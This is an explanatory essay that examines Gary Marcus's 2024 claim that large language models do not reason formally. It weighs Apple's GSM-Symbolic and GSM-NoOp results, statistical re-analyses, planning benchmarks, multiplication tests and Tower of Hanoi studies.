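# Gary Marcus's 2024 claim that large language models do not reason formally, and how it has held up

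## What did Marcus claim in October 2024, and what would count against it?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He has criticised the AI field's reliance on neural networks since the 1990s and has co-founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016. On 11 October 2024 he published a newsletter post, *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*. He argued that language models match patterns, that nobody can build reliable agents on them, and that AI needs an older technique called symbol manipulation.

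A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict text, and it can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. For years developers improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means using more data, larger networks and more computing power. By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI had also released o1, a reasoning model, which is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

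Formal reasoning means applying rules that hold whatever names or numbers go into them. Anyone who has the rule "double x" can apply it to 7, to 7,000 or to a number nobody has ever written down, because the rule doesn't depend on which values of x have come up before. A learner who has seen only that 2 goes with 4, 4 with 8 and 6 with 12 may have learned something weaker, an association between inputs and outputs in that range. It will probably produce 10 for 5, but we can't be sure what it will produce for 7,000.

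Such rules work through symbol manipulation. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) lists its parts: variables (x), instances (7), bindings that tie an instance to a variable (x is currently 7), and operations over variables (multiply by 2). Ordinary computer programs consist almost entirely of these parts. Neurosymbolic AI combines symbol manipulation with neural networks.

### The argument of the post

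Marcus was responding to a study by six Apple researchers, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which rewrote grade-school maths problems and found that the scores of LLMs fell. Marcus took his key quotation from a thread on X by the senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar, who wrote that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". The paper is more guarded. It concludes that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to" pattern matching, and it offers their inability to reason as a hypothesis. The result Marcus found most damning came from problems with an added irrelevant clause, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small.

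He then set out to show that this weakness was old. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen programs that answered questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. They added one distracting sentence to each paragraph. They made it from the question by swapping names and numbers for similar ones, replacing other nouns and adjectives with their opposites ("domestic" became "foreign") and attaching a made-up answer. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One paragraph described John Elway leading his team to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, with jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a program that had correctly named Elway changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

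Average accuracy across the sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%, measured by F1, which gives credit for partly right answers. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the test counted only the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which magnifies the effect of ordinary slips. With a single added sentence, picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while one of the strongest programs still fell from 80 to 47. None of the programs was an LLM, though, and the task was to find a phrase in a paragraph, so the study shows that an earlier generation of networks had a similar weakness, but not that LLMs fail for the same reason.

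Marcus's boldest claim is that if an irrelevant word or detail can change a model's answer, there is "just no way" to build reliable agents "on this foundation". Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The rest of Marcus's evidence is mainly that LLMs do worse on larger problems and break explicit rules. Someone who knows how to multiply can handle longer numbers by repeating the same steps, so Marcus reads a fall in accuracy on bigger problems as a sign that the system never had the procedure. He cites an analysis by the team of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, in which o1 did acceptably on small planning problems but got worse quickly on larger ones. He reports a similar decline in multiplication, including for o1, and notes that a calculator would score 100%. He adds that LLMs keep breaking the rules of chess,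 and he suspects that Tesla's planned robotaxis will handle common situations but struggle to reason about some others.

These items are not equally strong evidence. The planning and multiplication results are measurements. Marcus calls the chess evidence anecdotal, and the robotaxi remark is a guess about driving software, on which he expected systematic data would never appear. He tells people who dismiss each error individually that the failures are "too broad and systematic" for that. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks each error is a fluke, but a weaker one to a critic who accepts the pattern and proposes a different cause. For example, a solver that follows the right method throughout but gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step problem without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Marcus's implied reply is that a machine that really executes the rule, as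 a calculator does, should not make mistakes at all.

### Where the argument comes from

Marcus had been making this case for 26 years. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), he argued against psychologists who hoped that neural networks could explain the mind without rules or variables. People freely extend patterns to things they have never encountered. Told that all gronks are bleems and all bleems are blickets, anyone can work out that all gronks are blickets. Even seven-month-old infants can extend a pattern. In an experiment Marcus ran with colleagues, they listened to two minutes of syllables in a pattern like "ga na ga" and then noticed when entirely new syllables broke it. The question was whether the neural networks of the day could do the same.

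Marcus tested neural networks on one of the simplest possible rules, copying the input. The clearest account is in *Relations between Variables* (2003), the third chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). The network received four-digit binary numbers and had to return them unchanged, so the correct output for 1010 was 1010. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When Marcus then gave it 1111, the network generally returned 1110, whereas people who see the same examples answer 1111.

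The reason lies in the training method, back-propagation, which adjusts the connections between a network's nodes after each error. Each digit has its own input node and its own output node. For any one connection,

change in strength = learning rate × error signal at the receiving node × activity of the sending node.

If the last input digit is always 0, the last factor is always 0, so the connections that leave that node never change. On the output side, the adjustment for one digit does not depend on the errors on the others, so learning to copy the first three does not help the network copy the fourth. Marcus calls this training independence. Adding layers did not help. He also trained another network to invert all sixteen numbers (1110 becomes 0001), which gave its last input node many 1s. He then trained it to copy on a signal, using only numbers that end in 0, and it still could not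 copy 1111.

Marcus's complaint was that the usual training gives a network no reason to prefer the rule over all the other functions that fit the same examples. He did not find a flaw in the mathematics, because the last digit was 0 in every example the network had seen. He also rejects as incorrect the claim that such networks cannot represent rules, since a network with one input node, one output node and a connection of strength 2 doubles any number.

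Later work found that whether a network generalizes a rule such as copying depends a good deal on its design. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a convolutional network that learns to copy numbers of any length because it applies the same weights at every digit position. A fully connected network doesn't share weights this way, and *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that copying is just one of many possible mappings for it. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, also reuses its weights across positions in a text, so the 1998 proof does not automatically apply to it.

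Marcus carries forward an empirical generalisation that networks do well near their training examples and break down far from them. In *Deep Learning* (2018) he argued that the problem had persisted for nearly two decades, and in an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he described the Apple study as "basically showing the same thing" as his work on even and odd numbers. But "far" is hard to define. In 1998 the boundary was exact, because an input lay outside the training space if it contained a feature value that had never appeared in training. Nobody can draw that line for a system trained on much of the internet. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports an argument that almost all practical predictions from high-dimensional data are extrapolations, which would mean that working networks extrapolate all the time. Developers can also move the line by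 adding training examples, a remedy Marcus mentioned in 2018 but thought more useful for images than for language.

### How the press reported it

Some coverage attributed Marcus's words to Apple's study. AppleInsider's *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed* quoted his sentence about agents as something "the study concluded". The article also dated the Super Bowl example to 2019, the year of the book in which Marcus and Ernest Davis quoted it, so the writer was probably working from his post. On 13 October, Slashdot's *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability to Reason* (2024) repeated the misattribution.

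The headline of a Los Angeles Times column of 1 November, *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think*, continued "and possibly never will". The column said that the models "consistently" got the kiwi problem wrong, but Mirzadeh and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy, which was larger for some models than for others. The column also quoted Farajtabar's view that scaling would not fundamentally solve the problem. Marcus has long said the same elsewhere, but his October post does not mention scaling. Mind Matters quoted the post and raised the possibility that some kinds of thinking can't be mechanised. Marcus's view is nearly the opposite, since he thinks ordinary software already does the part that LLMs lack.

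### Three claims, and what would tell against them

Three claims in the post could each be right or wrong independently of the others: (a) LLMs of the time did not reason formally; (b) there is no way to build reliable agents on this foundation; (c) symbol manipulation is probably necessary for further progress. Marcus gave no dates for these claims and no score that would settle them, so testing them requires some interpretation of what he meant.

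Marcus's claim about reasoning covers the models of October 2024. These included o1, whose failures were part of his evidence, so o1 cannot also serve as a later test of the claim. It would count against the claim if those models gave consistent answers when names, numbers and irrelevant details changed, or if the tests that seemed to show otherwise were faulty. Success by later models would not directly refute the claim, but if they had the same basic design, it would undermine his explanation, because he blames "standard neural network architectures" for the failures.

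Even right answers may not settle whether a model reasons. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process of using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A test score does not show that process, and the model's written working may not either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant working, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Still, every example in the post is about behaviour. If hard and varied tests stopped turning up those failures, the burden of proof would fall on anyone who still said the reasoning was missing.

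The claim about agents is the most open to refutation, since "no way" allows no exceptions. But "reliable" is vague. Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that a calculator that is right 85% of the time "is garbage", and in the same conversation he acknowledged that recommendation engines make money without being perfect. A failure rate of one in fifty might be acceptable for an agent that repairs software but not for one in air traffic control. "This foundation" is also ambiguous. It could mean an LLM alone or any system with an LLM at its core, though the second reading is more natural because he was talking about building on something. On that reading, the claim fails if LLM-based agents complete long, consequential tasks at error rates that careful users accept. It also loses its main support if irrelevant changes stop altering the models' answers, because he based the claim on that sensitivity.

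Marcus hedged the claim about symbols. He writes that neurosymbolic AI is "likely a necessary condition for going forward", although in the sentence before he writes that symbol manipulation "must be part of the mix". The natural evidence against the claim would be a network that makes major progress on rule-governed problems with no code interpreter, proof checker or search program attached. But Marcus had already argued in 1998 that anyone who says a network does without symbols has to show that it is not a "covert implementation" of them, by comparing its predictions and internal states with those of a symbolic program. An LLM that had learned to bind variables internally would then count as a symbol manipulator, which is a coherent position but makes the claim very hard to disprove.

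Marcus also defines hybrids broadly. In 2020 he counted Google Search as one, along with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combined neural networks with tree search. He later described the Python programs that LLMs write as "outside symbolic code" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. By that standard, a single successful coding agent could count both against his claim about agents and in favour of his claim about symbols. The informative experiment is to remove the symbolic part and measure how much performance drops.

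## Did Apple's grade-school maths tests show that models do not reason?

Marcus's claim about the models of October 2024 relies heavily on Apple's study, which supports it less strongly than the headlines suggested. The study began with GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths word problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best LLMs answered about 95% of its test questions correctly. But the questions and answers are public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and high scores may partly reflect memorisation.

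Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of the questions, in a study published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They also set conditions on what could fill the blanks (for example, the answer had to be a whole number). They generated 50 versions from each template, so the resulting test, GSM-Symbolic, has 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100.

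They tested 25 models, 21 of them fairly small open models and four from OpenAI. Each prompt gave eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step. Some versions of the test made the problems longer, and another, GSM-NoOp, added one clause that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models, with averages over the sets in the last three columns:

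| Model | GSM8K, full test | The 100 originals | GSM-Symbolic | Two extra clauses | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic barely affected OpenAI's models. The irrelevant clause in GSM-NoOp lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with GSM-Symbolic, and the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell to 18%. So nearly all the evidence that the strongest models are brittle (they get a problem right and then fail when it changes in a way that should not matter) comes from GSM-NoOp, and the argument over GSM-Symbolic is mostly about small models.

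### Names, numbers and longer problems

Marcus quoted Farajtabar's remark that changing names can alter results by "~10%". In the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models were fairly robust to new names and much more sensitive to new numbers. When only the names changed, a model's score on the original questions was usually near the middle of its scores on the renamed sets, so the average hardly changed. The 10% is probably the gap between a model's higher and lower scores across those sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found that gap worrying, because they would not expect it from a pupil who understood the maths.

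Longer problems separated the models more clearly. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version cuts the rate again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the answer is $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the answer to $18. Phi-3-mini's average accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4% with one extra clause and to 37.5% with two.

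Mirzadeh and colleagues read the accelerating fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, since the number of steps grows only linearly. Occasional slips would not quite produce this curve either. If every added clause carried the same risk of error, each would remove the same share of the remaining right answers, but the first removed about 21% and the second 41%. The clauses may not have been equally hard, though. A conditional discount is more awkward than another rate, and the researchers caution in a footnote that a clause doesn't necessarily add exactly one step.

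A training experiment fits Marcus's account better. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a close relative of Phi-3-mini, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. The model got slightly better at problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses. This resembles the failure Marcus described in 1998. But o1-preview, which his claim also covers, scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% as the problems got longer, which is about what we would expect from a system that applies rules.

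### How much of the drop was chance?

Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 original questions right and averaged 82.1% on the variants, an apparent fall of 5.9 points. But 100 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's underlying success rate, much as 100 tosses give only a rough idea of whether a coin is fair. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around such an estimate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

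Here p is the observed rate (0.88), n is the number of questions (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so it includes 82.1%.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, applied this reasoning to Apple's results. Apple's team had compared the scores on 50 variant sets with the original score as if the original score were exact. The average over 50 sets is precise to within about a point, so nearly any gap would count as statistically significant under that test. Most of the uncertainty comes from the score on the 100 original questions, and Apple's calculation ignored it.

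Ivanova and colleagues were also unsurprised by the spread between sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were around 15 points apart. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 17 points apart. The real spread was, if anything, slightly narrower, probably because some templates are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard.

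In an appendix to the later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They point out that a pupil who can do all the grade-school questions on a test and none of the high-school ones may score 50%, but it would be odd to say the pupil has a 50% chance on each question. They also argue that a true reasoner who solves a problem once should solve it again when only the names change. They tested Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and found that it sometimes missed renamed versions of questions it had got right.

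They have a point, which is similar to Marcus's remark about calculators, but occasional slips in arithmetic would also make a solver miss some renamed versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people slip too and say they believe the amount is extremely small, but they did not measure it.

### Larger numbers

Arithmetic slips matter here because the variants tended to contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template is based on a question with 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't reproduce the original question.

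To gauge this effect, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain addition problems of different lengths and fitted a curve to their errors. They estimated that narrower number ranges, which include the original values, would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums in that problem right by 4.5 points, most of its 5.9-point drop. The estimated gain for a small Llama model from Meta was only 0.8 points. These figures extrapolate from one template, so they show that larger numbers could explain a drop, but not that they did.

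Apple's appendix reports that the equations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a problem with four equations, that difference would lower the chance of getting all four right by a little over two percentage points. The model's accuracy fell by about eight points, so arithmetic errors would explain only part of the drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the open models again. They used a statistical model suited to the design, in which the 50 versions of a question share a template and so tend to be easy or hard together. In simplified form:

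log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a variant

They fitted this 2,000 times for each model, drawing a new random selection of templates each time, to see how often the effect of being a variant changed sign. The change was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. After they corrected for having run 20 tests, it remained significant only in Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60% to 40%.

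They then added a term for the size of the numbers in the question, and four of the eight effects stopped being significant. One was Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 87% to 79.4% in the new run. That fall had been significant in the test that accounts for the templates (p = 0.013), although it would not have been by the cruder interval above. With the added term, it was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

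The results do not rule out a real fall in the other 12 models. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average fall across all 20 was about five points. With only 100 originals, a real fall of that size can easily miss statistical significance. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so their scores would tend to fall together if those questions were merely a little easier than their variants, as the variants' larger numbers suggest.

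Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the prompt for the eight affected models. When they asked phi-2 to write a Python function and ran it in an ordinary interpreter, the model did slightly better on the variants than on the original questions in one format (66.6% against 63%) and only slightly worse in another. It seems to have struggled mostly with calculation, though Marcus could fairly reply that the fix was to add symbolic code. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a small model trained for maths, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training, so Apple's diagnosis may well be right for those two.

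The new run also casts doubt on some of Apple's figures. In Apple's table, five basic models have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their versions trained to follow instructions. That is hard to believe, and it looks as if someone entered one model's score for both. Apple also reported that Gemma-7B fell from 50% to 25.6%, one of the largest drops in its study, but Długosz and colleagues found a drop from 48% to only 47.7%. They suspect that different versions of the models explain most of the mismatches between the two studies.

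Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, the longer problems and GSM-NoOp. Their criticism therefore weakens the argument that changing names and numbers reveals a lack of reasoning, but it doesn't address the 32 points that GPT-4o lost when problems included irrelevant clauses.

### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

In the best-known GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

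One objection is that a model that answers 185 is making a plausible guess about why the questioner mentioned the undersized kiwis, not failing to reason. Speakers usually mention a detail because it matters, and listeners rely on this. Someone who hears that five kiwis were undersized may reasonably wonder whether they count, especially since the sentence begins with "but". The literal answer is still 190, and many teachers would mark 185 wrong, but it would help to know how many people answer 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, though distracting sentences also lowered people's scores in Jia and Liang's test.

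Errors on other problems are harder to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers, 10 notebooks and a ream of paper, which now cost $6.75 per eraser, $11 per notebook and $19 for the paper. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. Although the inflation clause is odd, a reader who follows the question has no reason to use last year's prices, because it gives the current prices and is about what Liam should pay now.

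Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the objection that models reasonably assume the extra details matter. They replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause. A reader who was unsure whether such details mattered should have learned from these examples to ignore them. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. At least for these small models, a reasonable guess about the questioner's intentions can't fully explain the errors.

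GPT-4o, however, showed no clear drop in a later test when the added clause was judged truly irrelevant. In March 2026 researchers outside Apple repeated the test on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and on two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Opus write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with Apple's three published examples as a guide. On the 945 usable problems, they found drops much like those Apple had reported. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and kept only the 117 problems whose clauses it labelled truly irrelevant. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

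Progress in AI can't explain GPT-4o's recovery, because Apple tested the same model. The more likely explanation is that many of the clauses were ambiguous, in the re-run and probably in Apple's test too. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly does change the score. In one that was kept, four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. GPT-4o could evidently ignore an irrelevant number, which a model that matched surface patterns and turned every number into an operation would not do.

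The re-run also has weaknesses. A score near 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the re-run could have missed a small effect, but not one of 30 points. Opus also served as a second auditor and kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two agreed only modestly beyond chance (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The drops disappeared under either auditor's selection, which is somewhat reassuring.

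A more serious worry is that both auditors are LLMs. If LLMs tend to be misled by a certain kind of clause, an LLM auditor may also tend to call that kind ambiguous, and the filter will then remove exactly the problems that mislead them. One rejected clause, "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", is very similar to the one in the inflation problem, which o1-preview got wrong and most people would probably call clear. Human auditors or human solvers could test this.

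This evidence weakens claim (a), that the models of the time did not reason formally, but does not refute it. GPT-4o and o1-preview handled new names and numbers about as well as the originals, and GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added seems to owe much to ambiguous questions. But the inflation error was a clear mistake, and several small models did behave much as Marcus described. It is hard to tell how often the strong models made mistakes as clear as the inflation one, because the paper prints only three of the added clauses.

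## How have later reasoning models done on the kinds of task he listed?

Marcus's other evidence came from planning, long multiplication and chess. All three have exact rules, and a program can check the answers, so the dispute over ambiguous wording in GSM-NoOp does not arise. Since 2024 the best models have become far better at planning and seem to have improved at multiplication, but some of these models still do worse when only the names in a problem change.

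### Planning

The planning result came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on it within about a week of the model's release. In the main task, Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one block at a time. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8%, while the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6%.

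The researchers then disguised the same problems by changing the words for the objects and actions. No ordinary LLM solved as many as 5% of these. o1-preview solved 52.8%, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and required 20 to 40 steps. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it correctly called 27 impossible and offered a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the small problems, disguised or not, in about a quarter of a second each. So Marcus had good reason to cite planning in 2024.

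The picture has changed a great deal since. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings. These are the numbers of problems solved:

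| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were changed, so Marcus's complaint still applies to it in a weaker form. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google, solved only 6% fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the changed names, and it may have drawn on similar problems from its training to solve those. But on the four types it never recognised, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under ordinary names.

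Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed on some problems that an easy general method can solve. In one type, an elevator has to take passengers to their floors, and delivering them one at a time always works. The conventional planners solved all 45 of these problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. The largest have hundreds of passengers, so the model may have used a correct method but made mistakes in keeping track of the steps.

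Results on PlanBench itself vary widely. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave models the disguised Blocksworld problems without a planner attached. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%, but GPT-5.4 solved 33%, fewer than o1-preview had in 2024. An LLM graded the answers, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers again, its scores differed by 6 points on this task and by up to 12 on others. Using an LLM is a poor way to grade plans, but it can't explain a gap of more than 60 points. Neither study tested o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

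### Multiplication and chess

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits. GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit numbers.

There is little evidence on newer models. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check with seven problems, OpenAI's reasoning models of May 2025 solved every problem except a nine-digit multiplication. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30. Some of the improvement may not be real, because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer to the hardest problem in the first run, so an exactly correct answer would have been marked wrong. It is also unclear from the write-up whether the models could run code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. There seem to be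 no published results for the leading models of 2026 on longer numbers, where o1 had trouble.

Recent research on small models mostly addresses a different question. *Close enough?* (2026) gave five small open models only ten tokens (short pieces of text) for each answer, so the models had no room to write out any working.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for judging Marcus's explanation. A digit in the middle of a product depends on many pairs of digits in the two numbers, and on carries from the right. Bai and colleagues found that a transformer with standard training settled on a solution that ignored some of these long-range connections. When they added a training signal that made the network predict the running sum as well, it learned to multiply. This is close to Marcus's 1998 argument that ordinary training gives a network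 no particular reason to find the rule. It also suggests that a different training signal can fix the problem without a separate symbolic component.

Chess is the weakest evidence of the three, because Marcus gave anecdotes and no rate of illegal moves to compare with later results. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that generative AI "doesn't work for the type of formal reasoning you need in chess". Winning games would not show that a model can reason formally, because it could play familiar openings well and still break the rules in an unfamiliar position. A good test would count illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, without giving the model a list of legal moves or a second try.

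### Slips or a missing rule?

A model's accuracy may fall on bigger problems because it hasn't learned the rule, or only because it makes occasional mistakes, as the earlier 100-step example showed. In general, if each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ.

If o1-preview's short Blocksworld plans averaged eight steps, the formula implies that its 97.8% success rate on them required a p of about 0.997. It should then have completed about 92% of 30-step plans, but it managed only 23.6% on plans of 20 to 40 steps. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the drop. The error rate may have risen, since more blocks mean more to keep track of. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that a cap on o1-preview's reasoning was holding down its scores.

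Knowing whether a model fails on the same problems every time would help more. A careless solver slips at random, so it will often get a problem right on the next try, and its first mistake can come almost anywhere. A solver that lacks the rule will keep failing on certain inputs, even short ones. A clear drop in accuracy when only the names change also points to a missing rule.

Some of Gemini 3 Pro's failures look like slips. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on digging chosen blocks out of separate towers and stacking them in order. As the problems grew, it began to fail on some and not others, but it still found the shortest possible plan for some with more than 100 chosen blocks, which take at least 198 moves. A model that had only memorised small cases would not get that far. When each tower held two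 of the chosen blocks, however, it fell back on a less efficient method, and its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary.

Other failures do look like a missing rule. In a puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland", Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only N and M and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was nearly always right with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another. Models did well on easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, so difficulty with arithmetic or family relations can't explain the failures.

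Reasoning models did better, but many were still inconsistent. On a puzzle about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, with large swings between versions of the puzzle. o1-preview averaged above 70% and varied much less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder maths problems. The paper is inconsistent about o3-mini, listing it among the models with strong fluctuations in the introduction but reporting only weak ones in the results. The study covers only a few puzzles, and its leading models date from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't show whether current models have the same problem.

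### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Six Apple researchers, including Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but one short rule solves the puzzle for any n. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning on puzzles that were far too large for them to solve.

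Marcus thought this was devastating. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he pointed out that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the puzzle with a computer program in 1957 and that first-semester students routinely solve it. If a billion-dollar system could not, he saw little chance of models like Claude or o3 leading to artificial general intelligence. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, thought the study got far more attention than it deserved and considered the puzzle one more trick question that LLMs get wrong.

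One objection is that the models ran out of space, since a 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and a model has to write out all of them. The Apple researchers replied that the collapse began at around 100 to 200 moves, well within the limits, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

That is a good answer on output limits, but the models could still have failed through slips. A solver that gets 2.5% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake at around move 40 on average. It would complete a six-disk puzzle, which takes 63 moves, only about 20% of the time, yet the models began to collapse on puzzles larger than that. Each move seems to have become less reliable as the puzzles grew, which a constant rate of slips does not predict and a missing rule does not fully explain.

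*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, rather than for the moves themselves. For 15 disks, o3 and three other models produced correct programs with very high accuracy. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program, which appears in many textbooks. Still, they could state the general rule, even though reasoning models failed to apply it when listing the moves themselves. Marcus counts running such a program as symbol manipulation, so the result supports his view as much as it counts against it.

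Some of the river-crossing puzzles Apple used have no solution. In these puzzles, groups have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable cases, and the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. So Apple's river-crossing result doesn't hold up, but its Tower of Hanoi result mostly does, at least for the models of that time. In later tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of varying length.

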